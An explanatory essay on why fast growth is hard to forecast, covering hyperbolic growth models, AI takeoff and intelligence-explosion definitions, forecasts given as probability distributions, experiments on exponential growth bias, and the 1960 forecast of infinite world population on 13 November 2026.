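# Why fast technological change is hard to judge, and why AI takeoff is better forecast as a probability distribution than as a date

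## Growth curves, takeoff and forecasts given as probabilities

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do nearly all office work. People often give a timeline as a single year, which is hard to forecast for two reasons. First, AI capability grows exponentially on many of the scales in use, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Second, when growth accelerates, a small change in the assumed rate can move the date of a sudden jump by decades. Many forecasters therefore spread probability across all the periods in which the event might happen, instead of picking a year, and keep some for the possibility that it never does.

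### Three growth equations

A quantity x grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each equal period, so dx/dt = c, where t is time and c is a constant. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in each period, so dx/dt = gx, where g is the growth rate. Its doubling time is then constant, at about 0.69/g. Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = cx^(1+e), where e is a positive constant (not the base of natural logarithms). The percentage growth rate is then cx^e, which rises with x, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

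All three quantities in the table start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year, with c and g both set to 0.1 and e set to 1.

| Years elapsed | Linear, dx/dt = c | Exponential, dx/dt = gx | Hyperbolic, dx/dt = cx^(1+e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
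| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. The intervals keep halving, and their infinite series adds up to 10 years. In general, growing by a small amount dx from x takes a time of dx/(cx^(1+e)). Adding up those times from the starting value x0 to infinity gives 1/(e·c·x0^e), which is finite for any e above zero. With the table's numbers, this is 1/(1 × 0.1 × 1), or 10 years.

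That date is very sensitive to e. Lower e from 1 to 0.5 and it moves from 10 years to 20. At 0.1 it is 100 years, and at zero the growth is merely exponential and the date disappears. Yet after two years the quantity stands at 1.25 if e is 1, at 1.23 if e is 0.5 and at 1.22 if e is zero, so an observer whose measurements are off by a few percent cannot tell a singularity in year 10 from no singularity at all. The starting value matters too, which is why *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* describes the singularity as "movable". (It was a curve of this family, fitted to world population in 1960, that gave the date 13 November 2026 for an infinite number of people.)

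Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the date when a hyperbolic model reaches infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. A hyperbola can still describe a long stretch of the growth, much as an exponential describes the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens.

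Ord also separates hyperbolic growth from the wider class of superexponential growth, meaning any growth whose doubling time gets shorter as it proceeds. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is superexponential, but unlike hyperbolic growth, it stays finite at every date if the pattern continues. The difference matters for AI because improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time. If every round takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many fit in before any given date, so growth stays finite however large the gain per round. Ord therefore regards superexponential growth without a singularity as the default case. His argument against a singularity gives little reason to expect slow growth.

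### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days (quoted by the research group AI Impacts). Others measure different periods. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An analysis from the funder Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can readily automate 100%. If AI took eight years to get from 20% to 100% and then two days to become superintelligent, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition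 but would last eight years by Open Philanthropy's.

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The glossary in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI building better AI, faster each time, resulting in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". This definition is looser and slightly inconsistent, since growth that speeds up with every round is superexponential. The same paper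 notes that many researchers reject the idea altogether.

### Where a sudden jump can come from

AI's effects on the world can jump even when AI itself improves smoothly. Suppose the cost of having AI do a certain job starts at 16 times a worker's wage and halves every year. For four years no employer saves money by switching, and in the fifth year all of them do. The cost falls smoothly, but the effect is sudden because it depends on whether the cost is below the wage. Chess is a similar case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no point at which more than ten years of progress arrived at once. Over the same years, computers went from losing to the best human players to beating all of them. (Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord points out, so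 steady progress in rating points is exponential progress in the odds of winning.) To predict a jump of this kind, a forecaster needs both a good curve and the location of the threshold, and for AI the threshold is often harder to know.

Growth can also become sudden when feedback shortens the doubling time. Ord retells a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI does the research that doubles computing speed. Each doubling makes the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the whole infinite series would finish in four years.

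Chan and colleagues put estimates into the same kind of model. They assume full automation of AI research, so that the research workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, and get the hyperbolic equation with e at 0.39. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than today. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate that with the same first doubling the equation reaches infinity at 19 months. The formula can't be trusted over the two months between a tenfold speed-up and infinity. Chan and colleagues themselves call the infinite result impossible, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

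The value 0.39 is also very uncertain. It depends on whether a growing AI workforce more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which economists summarise in a number r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates; at 1 it stays steady, and below 1 it slows even with the feedback loop. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with no explosion. The calculation also ignores shortages of computing power and data, and the estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, which may have made research effort look more productive than it was. Chan and colleagues list factors that could instead make r higher than estimated, including improvements made after a model's main training, which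 most estimates leave out.

The remaining case is a true break in the trend, where progress jumps ahead of its earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such breaks in years of progress at that earlier rate. If a record of 600 has been rising by two units a year, and a new machine raises it to 800 five years later, a hundred years of progress have arrived in five, which is a break of 95 years. By this measure, nuclear weapons were a break of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. Across 38 trends, AI Impacts knows of ten events that clearly produced a break of more than a century. It chose trends likely to contain breaks, so they are presumably less frequent in technology in general.

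Breaks of this size do happen, and extrapolation would not have predicted them. But whether something counts as a break depends on the expected curve. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven breaks of ten years or more against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a suitable hyperbola.

### Reading a forecast spread over years

Uncertainty about growth produces lopsided uncertainty about dates. Take the hyperbolic equation again, with c at 0.1 and x0 at 1, and let e be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability. Although these values are evenly spaced, the dates fall after 50, 25, 17, 12.5 and 10 years, so most are close together at the early end and one is much later. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed. If e might also be zero or less, there is some probability that the date never arrives. A forecaster may also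 doubt the equation itself, and Ord's argument about rounds gives a reason to. This is model uncertainty, and estimating e more carefully does not remove it.

A probability distribution over dates records all this. The table below shows an invented example that a forecaster might give at the end of 2026 for some fixed AI milestone. The last column shows the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of each period.

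| Period | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 12% | 24% |
| 2030 | 10% | 34% |
| 2031 | 8% | 42% |
| 2032 | 7% | 49% |
| 2033 | 6% | 55% |
| 2034–2040 | 21% (3% a year) | 76% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% (1% a year) | 86% |
| 2051–2070 | 5% | 91% |
| 2071–2100 | 4% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. The median is 2033, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mean, the average date weighted by probability, is 2037, counting only the 95% of cases in which the milestone arrives at all. A forecaster can give all three dates without contradiction. Giving only 2029 as a prediction would be misleading, because on these numbers there is a 76% chance that the year ends without the milestone.

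The 80% interval runs from the date when cumulative probability reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. Here it starts in 2028 and, if the probability within each period is spread evenly, ends in 2066. The 10% after the interval includes the probability of "never".

The far tail affects these figures differently. Moving the 4% in the 2071–2100 row to the year 2200 changes the mean from 2037 to 2042 but leaves the mode, median and interval unchanged. Assigning any probability to "never" leaves the forecast without a finite mean, which is why the 2037 above is conditional. Raising "never" to 30% and shrinking everything else in proportion moves the median from 2033 to 2038, although the most likely year is still 2029. The interval then has no upper end, because the cumulative probability stops at 70%. If "never" is above 50%, there is no median either.

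Real forecasts have a similar shape. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, that peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Two such forecasts can also be compared only if they are about the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

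Reducing the invented forecast to "2033" keeps the median but discards the rest, including a 12% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and a 14% chance that it comes after 2050 or never. How much does that loss matter to a critic who judges the forecast in 2033, and to an official who has to plan before then?

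## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Every AI forecast, whether a single year or a full distribution, starts from some idea of how fast progress is going. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks most people get this speed wrong. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called the future "widely misunderstood" because earlier generations expected it to be much like their present. He calls this habit the "intuitive linear view". In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he described people who tell him that some technology is a hundred years away. He agrees that it would take a hundred years at today's rate of progress, but he expects progress to speed up so that it takes only 25.

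Kurzweil argues that people expect growth to continue in a straight line, while technology grows exponentially or faster. Psychologists have tested the claim about people since the 1970s and have repeatedly found that they greatly underestimate exponential growth. These experiments can't settle the claim about technology, because in most of them the experimenter chose the growth curve.

### Extending a growing series

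Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first of these experiments in 1975. In such experiments, participants see an index, for example of pollution, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. They then estimate its value five years later by intuition. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), sum up the 1975 results in a formula. If the index really grows by a factor of e^b each year, where b is the growth rate and e is about 2.718, people extend it as if the factor were αe^(βb). β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account, and α is their readiness to give large numbers whatever the series. For an unbiased person, both equal 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a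 graph. If α is 1, such a person would expect the index above to reach about 400 after seeing the numbers and about 180 after seeing the graph.

Giving people more data made their answers worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of an exponential curve. Students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, which was closer to the truth. They were no more sensitive to the growth rate, since β, the measure of that sensitivity, was near zero in every group. The larger gaps between the numbers seem only to have made them more willing to give a large answer.

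In 1979 the same two psychologists ran three experiments on duckweed spreading over a pond, to test whether people judge exponential growth better when it isn't presented as numbers. Participants still underestimated the growth. According to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), people in this line of research tend to extrapolate exponentially, but with too small an exponent.

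Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that a seminal early study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed, though researchers cite it more and more. The general finding doesn't depend on any one study, however, and researchers could test it on real growth during the coronavirus pandemic.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020 to guess the total number of cases on each of the past five days. US cases were doubling about every three days at the time. On average, participants underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses rose in nearly a straight line while the actual curve steepened.

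In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict the impact of COVID-19 by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate quarter of the public, but they too substantially underestimated the pandemic's size. This is weaker evidence of exponential growth bias than a laboratory result, because the experts also had to guess what governments and the public would do.

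### Straight lines or weakened exponentials

Kurzweil's linear view and the 1975 formula are different explanations, although they often predict similar answers. Someone who keeps adding the index's last yearly gain, 93, will reach 613 after five years. Using a fifth of the true growth rate instead gives about 400 if α is 1 and about 650 if α is 1.1.

Falling series help distinguish between the explanations. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that shrank exponentially, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403. A straight line through the last two values drops below zero within a year, so someone extrapolating linearly would predict far too much change. The typical student who had to predict a later value still predicted too little, though the error was much smaller than with rising series. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right.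 Timmers and Wagenaar attribute the smaller error to the fact that a falling series has already covered most of the distance to the answer, and that zero limits how far off a guess can be.

Jones (1984) argues in *Perception of inflation* that a third account explains people's estimates of inflation better. In this account, people fit a polynomial, a curve that bends upwards but eventually rises more slowly than an exponential. The experiment with three, five and seven data points is hard to reconcile with this. Where the exponential reaches about 8,100, the simplest polynomial through three of the points reaches 737, and the one through seven reaches 4,035. If students were fitting polynomials, those who saw more points should have given higher answers, but they gave lower ones.

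Economists have applied simpler versions of these models to interest, and Schonger and Sele (2021) compare them in *Intuition and exponential growth*. Stango and Zinman (2009) keep β and fix α at 1, so that people account for compounding but use too low an exponent. Levy and Tasoff (2016) model a person's belief as a weighted average of exponential and linear growth. The table applies both models to $1,000 earning 7% a year, with β and the weight each set to one half for illustration.

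| Years | True balance | Straight line | Half the exponent (Stango and Zinman) | Average of exponential and straight line (Levy and Tasoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,967 | $1,700 | $1,403 | $1,834 |
| 20 | $3,870 | $2,400 | $1,967 | $3,135 |
| 40 | $14,974 | $3,800 | $3,870 | $9,387 |

A straight-line forecast underestimates exponential growth slightly over ten years and greatly over forty. A weakened exponential becomes inaccurate sooner, and its early estimates are even lower than the straight line's. After forty years the two estimates are almost equal, so a researcher who asks only about a distant date may not be able to tell which method a person is using.

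Many people seem to expect retirement savings to grow in a straight line. In an experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants made this error over a 40-year period and so grossly underestimated their final balance. The same error leads borrowers to underestimate how fast a debt will grow. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, blame it for people saving too little and borrowing too much. The error is not just carelessness. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies, including Levy and Tasoff's, that found the bias in people with more mathematical training and in people who stood to earn money for correct answers.

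In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. A general inability to read graphs or look ahead therefore doesn't explain people's errors with exponential curves.

### What reduces the error

People judge exponential growth very differently depending on how the question is worded. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering, a scenario with 974 cases of a disease (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Some students read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others read that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Some estimated how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others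 estimated how long it would take to reach a million.

| Growth rate as stated | Question | Right answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

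Dates are easier partly because of arithmetic. An answer of 256,000 is too low by a factor of about four, which is only two doublings, so the curve reaches the right number six days later. Timmers and Wagenaar found something similar in 1977 with a falling series. Students who had to say when the series would reach a given level did better than those who had to predict the level.

Schonger and Sele also asked what the country would gain by slowing the spread from 26% to 9% a day. It would avoid about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median answer was 8,600 among students who had read percentages and 82,000 among those who had read doubling times. They also asked how many more days the country would have before reaching a million cases. The correct answer was 50, and the medians were 60 for the percentage group and 50 for the doubling-time group. An official who wants the public to see the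 benefit of slowing something down should probably describe it as time gained.

Knowing about the bias does little to protect people from it. Among the students who estimated case numbers, 83% of those who had read percentages and 91% of those who had read doubling times thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but most of them had guessed too low themselves. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy. They point out that a calculator can correct bad arithmetic but doesn't help people who misunderstand how exponential growth works. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most consistent linear thinkers tended to be especially confident.

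Most earlier attempts to improve people's judgments of exponential growth through instruction failed, but Lammers and colleagues had some success with a three-sentence message. It told participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. Participants' guesses of case numbers over the previous week then showed a more curved rise, and their support for social distancing increased. In another experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Those who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered at once.

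That result seems to conflict with the older research, in which extending a series year by year was no better than estimating the final value directly. The likely explanation is that working in steps helps people who already know the growth rate. Each three-day step matched the doubling time, so participants only had to keep doubling. In the older experiments, people had to infer the yearly growth factor from the series, and they applied the same low factor at every step.

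Logarithmic graphs can also help people judge exponential growth. On these graphs equal distances stand for equal multiples, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, which people extend well. Hutzler and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With average growth of 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic graphs were about right, and at 34% they were still better than estimates from ordinary graphs. At higher rates people underestimated with both, and the ordinary graph was clearly worse only when its axis ran up to 10,000, which made the early growth look flat. The volunteers had read an explanation of logarithmic scales beforehand, which newspaper readers may not have done.

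### Meikle and Bonner's experiments on AI

Few of these experiments concern technology. In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner ran two experiments with several hundred Americans to test two explanations for why people might misjudge AI. People may be unaware of how fast AI is improving because of exponential growth bias. They may also be unwilling to accept where the improvement leads because they don't want to live with machines smarter than they are, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. The questions were about relations between people and AI decades from now. In one, participants imagined AI equal to human intelligence in 20 years and said how positive they felt about that future.

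The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* reports support for both explanations. Participants underestimated AI's capabilities, and they rejected the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they had predicted its rate themselves. Meikle concludes that people will, on average, be surprised by how quickly AI advances.

The evidence of unwillingness is in one way more persuasive, because a researcher can compare participants' conclusions with the predictions those participants made, without needing to know the future. But a person can expect fast growth in computing and still have good reasons to doubt that it will produce machines superior to people. To separate doubt from dislike, a researcher could check whether people accept the pleasant consequences of the same growth but reject the unpleasant ones. Meikle's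 (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, includes a study with that aim.

The evidence of unawareness has a different weakness. Meikle's dissertation treats underestimating what AI can do now and underestimating how fast it will improve as separate questions. Researchers can check answers about present abilities against the facts, but people who get them wrong may just not have followed the news. Answers about AI decades ahead can't be checked yet, so a researcher who calls them too low is assuming they already know how fast AI will improve.

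In the university's release, Meikle illustrates the bias by asking whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. The release gives the value of the doubled penny as "more than 184 billion dollars", but 2^64 pennies are worth about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. The penny passes a billion dollars at the 37th doubling and $184 billion at the 45th, with 19 doublings left. Few readers would notice the error without doing the calculation.

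### From a known curve to AI

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people tend to predict linear change and suggests that AI may be "another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". In the experiments, however, the exponential answer is correct because the experimenter stipulates that growth will continue. Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value the series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". AI forecasters disagree mostly about whether that condition will hold.

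Some technologies keep growing exponentially for years, while others level off. According to Meikle's dissertation, biochemists planned in 1990 to read the human genome in 15 years, though they had read only a ten-thousandth of it in the year before. At that pace the job would have taken 10,000 years, but they counted on exponential growth in computing speed and finished in 13. A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* gives transport as an opposite example, with decades of extremely rapid progress followed by decades of stagnation. Since many kinds of growth level off, people who guess below the exponential may be using sensible knowledge of the world, even though their answers count as errors in the experiment.

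Correcting people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth can lead them to overestimate how long it will continue. The United States had about 200,000 coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020, and participants in the experiments learned that cases were doubling every three days. At that rate, the total would have passed a million in about a week. It passed a million in late April, after the spread had slowed, partly because people had changed their behaviour. The exponential projection was still useful as a warning, but it was badly wrong as a forecast.

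A forecast's error depends on how far ahead it extends. For example, a quantity might start at 1, almost double in the first period and level off at 100 in an S-shaped curve, reaching 91 after ten periods. A forecaster who repeated the first period's gain would have predicted 11, about eight times too low, and one who assumed it would double every period would have predicted 1,024, about eleven times too high. Five periods later, the straight-line forecast would be about six times too low and the exponential forecast more than 300 times too high.

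Researchers also disagree about how to extrapolate real data on AI. The evaluation group METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends this trend and gets systems "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". But a system that can do tasks 5,000 times as long is not obviously 5,000 times as capable, and the paper leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that growth had already passed its steepest point. METR's own study had concluded that such curves put that point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. S-shaped forecasts look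 fragile too, if the same kind of curve can put the steepest point either in the past or far in the future.

Someone forecasting an AI timeline also has to name a date, and Schonger and Sele's median student answered that kind of question correctly. But those students knew the starting number, the growth rate and the threshold. An AI forecaster has to estimate all three, so someone who understands compound growth may still name a date decades too early.

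## The 1960 forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

Three researchers at the University of Illinois made an error of this kind in 1960, although they understood accelerating growth better than most people. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who worked on self-regulating systems, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. A month before that date, DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the actual population at around 8.3 billion, citing the UN. The three researchers published their equation and a margin of error for the date, so we can see which part of the forecast failed.

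### Growth that rises with numbers

Models of population usually start from the exponential equation, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of individuals and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. In a limited environment, crowding usually lowers the growth rate a, and the population levels off in an S-shaped curve, as biologists had seen with fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that creatures that can't communicate well compete with one another for food, while people can form coalitions because they communicate, until humanity acts almost like a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better living conditions and faster growth. Lecture slides in RPI's *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018) suggest ways this could happen, including more specialised jobs, less fighting and better technology.

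The three researchers therefore let a rise with the population, as a = a0·N^(1/k), and left it to the data to determine a0 and k. This gives the hyperbolic equation, with its exponent e equal to 1/k. The solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where t is the date, K is a constant and t0 is the date on which N becomes infinite. They called t0 "doomsday".

If k is 1, each doubling of the population takes half of the time left until t0. In 1960, with about 67 years to go, the next doubling should have taken about 34 years and the one after it about 17. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) calculates that by this formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

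### From an eleven-year range to a Friday

The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy another. They then chose the values of t0, K and k that brought the curve closest to the data:

| Quantity | Best fit | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| t0, the date of infinite population | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| k, the exponent | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |
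| K, the constant | 179 billion | ± 14 billion |

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The margin of error for the date is 5.50 years either way, from May 2021 to May 2032. If that is one standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution, 13 November 2026 had about one chance in 5,000 of being the right day, even assuming the equation was correct.

A hundredth of a year is almost four days, so 2026.87 could be any date from 12 to 16 November. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, pointing to the margin of error in the paper's equations. The 1960 paper's title gave the day without that margin. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) also left it out and called that Friday the "most likely date". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that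 most readers probably got lost in the mathematics, but that the fixed date was unforgettable.

The researchers also argued that the date was stable. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. These errors are all measured from the date they had just calculated, so at most they show that older data pointed to a similar date.

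More recent estimates of past populations cast doubt even on that. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used figures going back to 10,000 BCE and found that growth before 1700 followed a slower curve, which would have reached infinity in 3130. On those figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's time would have given a date eleven centuries after 2026. The speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1693, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

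Von Foerster and colleagues also took comfort from having to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. In terms of time, this is correct, since 69 years is about 4% of 1,958. But on their curve, the population had doubled only about five times since the year 0, and it would have to double infinitely many times in those 69 years.

### Ahead of the curve, then far behind

For more than thirty years the real population was larger than the formula predicted. The table compares the year the 1960 curve reaches each total with the year the population reached it. The actual dates for 4 and 8 billion come from *News just in* by the mathematician Hart (2026), and the others from the RPI slides.

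| Population | Year on the 1960 curve | Actual year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1965 | 1960 | 5 years early |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 | 6 years early |
| 5 billion | 1990 | 1988 | 2 years early |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 | 3 years late |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 | 11 years late |
| 8 billion | 2004 | 2022 | 18 years late |

Scientists revisited the forecast while it still looked accurate. *Science* published James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987 (both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted doomsday, but MacEachern says the forecast began to lose accuracy around 1993.

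The problem was visible in the growth rate before it was visible in the total population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required only 1.7% in 1968, so the population was pulling ahead of the curve. By about 1980 the formula required more than 2.1%, a rate the world has never exceeded, and by the start of 2020 it required 14%. Because of its earlier lead, the population stayed above the curve for more than a decade after it began growing more slowly than the formula required.

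Humanity kept gaining in numbers, communication and technology, but the feedback in the equation had stopped working, so its growth rate no longer rose with them. Roodman explains that for most of history, new ideas about farming and herding ultimately led to more people, with little change in living standards. In the last century or so, most of the world has become richer while women have had fewer children. According to Hart, the average has fallen from five children per woman in 1960 to 2.2, and annual births per thousand people from 32 to 16.

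### Parameter error and model uncertainty

The forecast has already failed, even though its margin of error extends to 2032. With t0 at the end of that range, the formula gives more than 30 billion people in November 2026, about four times the actual population.

The margin of ± 5.50 years estimates parameter error, which is how far scatter in the data could have shifted t0 if the equation is right and stays right. By that measure, it did well. When Yakovenko fitted a similar curve to population data from 1700 to 2000, which included four more decades, he got 2030, a date inside the original range. After 2000, the data stopped following the curve. The margin did not account for model uncertainty, the possibility that the equation would stop fitting. More data from before 1960 would have narrowed the margin without making the forecast more reliable.

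The margin was probably too narrow even for parameter error, because a later date with a slightly higher k can produce almost the same curve over the years already observed. Yakovenko describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted data up to 2000 with the date fixed in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, and found best values for k of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a doomsday of about 2100 with k at 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The 1960 margin for k was 0.009, which covers very little of this range.

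Von Foerster and colleagues could have allowed for model uncertainty by giving some probability to the population never becoming infinite. They had reason to, because they knew that their formula breaks down in the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. They explained that the idea of a communicating population loses its meaning so far back. They could have asked whether the formula would also break down in the future, when people might communicate as well as ever but want fewer children.

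Later forecasters have fixed this flaw by changing the equation, but their new equations may also be wrong. Willms prefers a curve that levels off at a maximum the Earth can support. Yakovenko adds a term that makes the population peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. The UN's figure for 2026 is already slightly higher, though Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run a little lower than the UN's. Hart reports that the best current estimates put the peak at 10.3 billion, towards the end of the century.

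### Whether the authors meant it

The paper's subtitle forecasts that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last ...". The last page discusses how to stop that growth. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that this would require halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion. Cohen complains that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation doesn't allow for this, but the paper recommends it, and the birth rate has since halved.

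Rocha (2026), who discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek warning that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Time's 1960 report supports this, since it said that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population.

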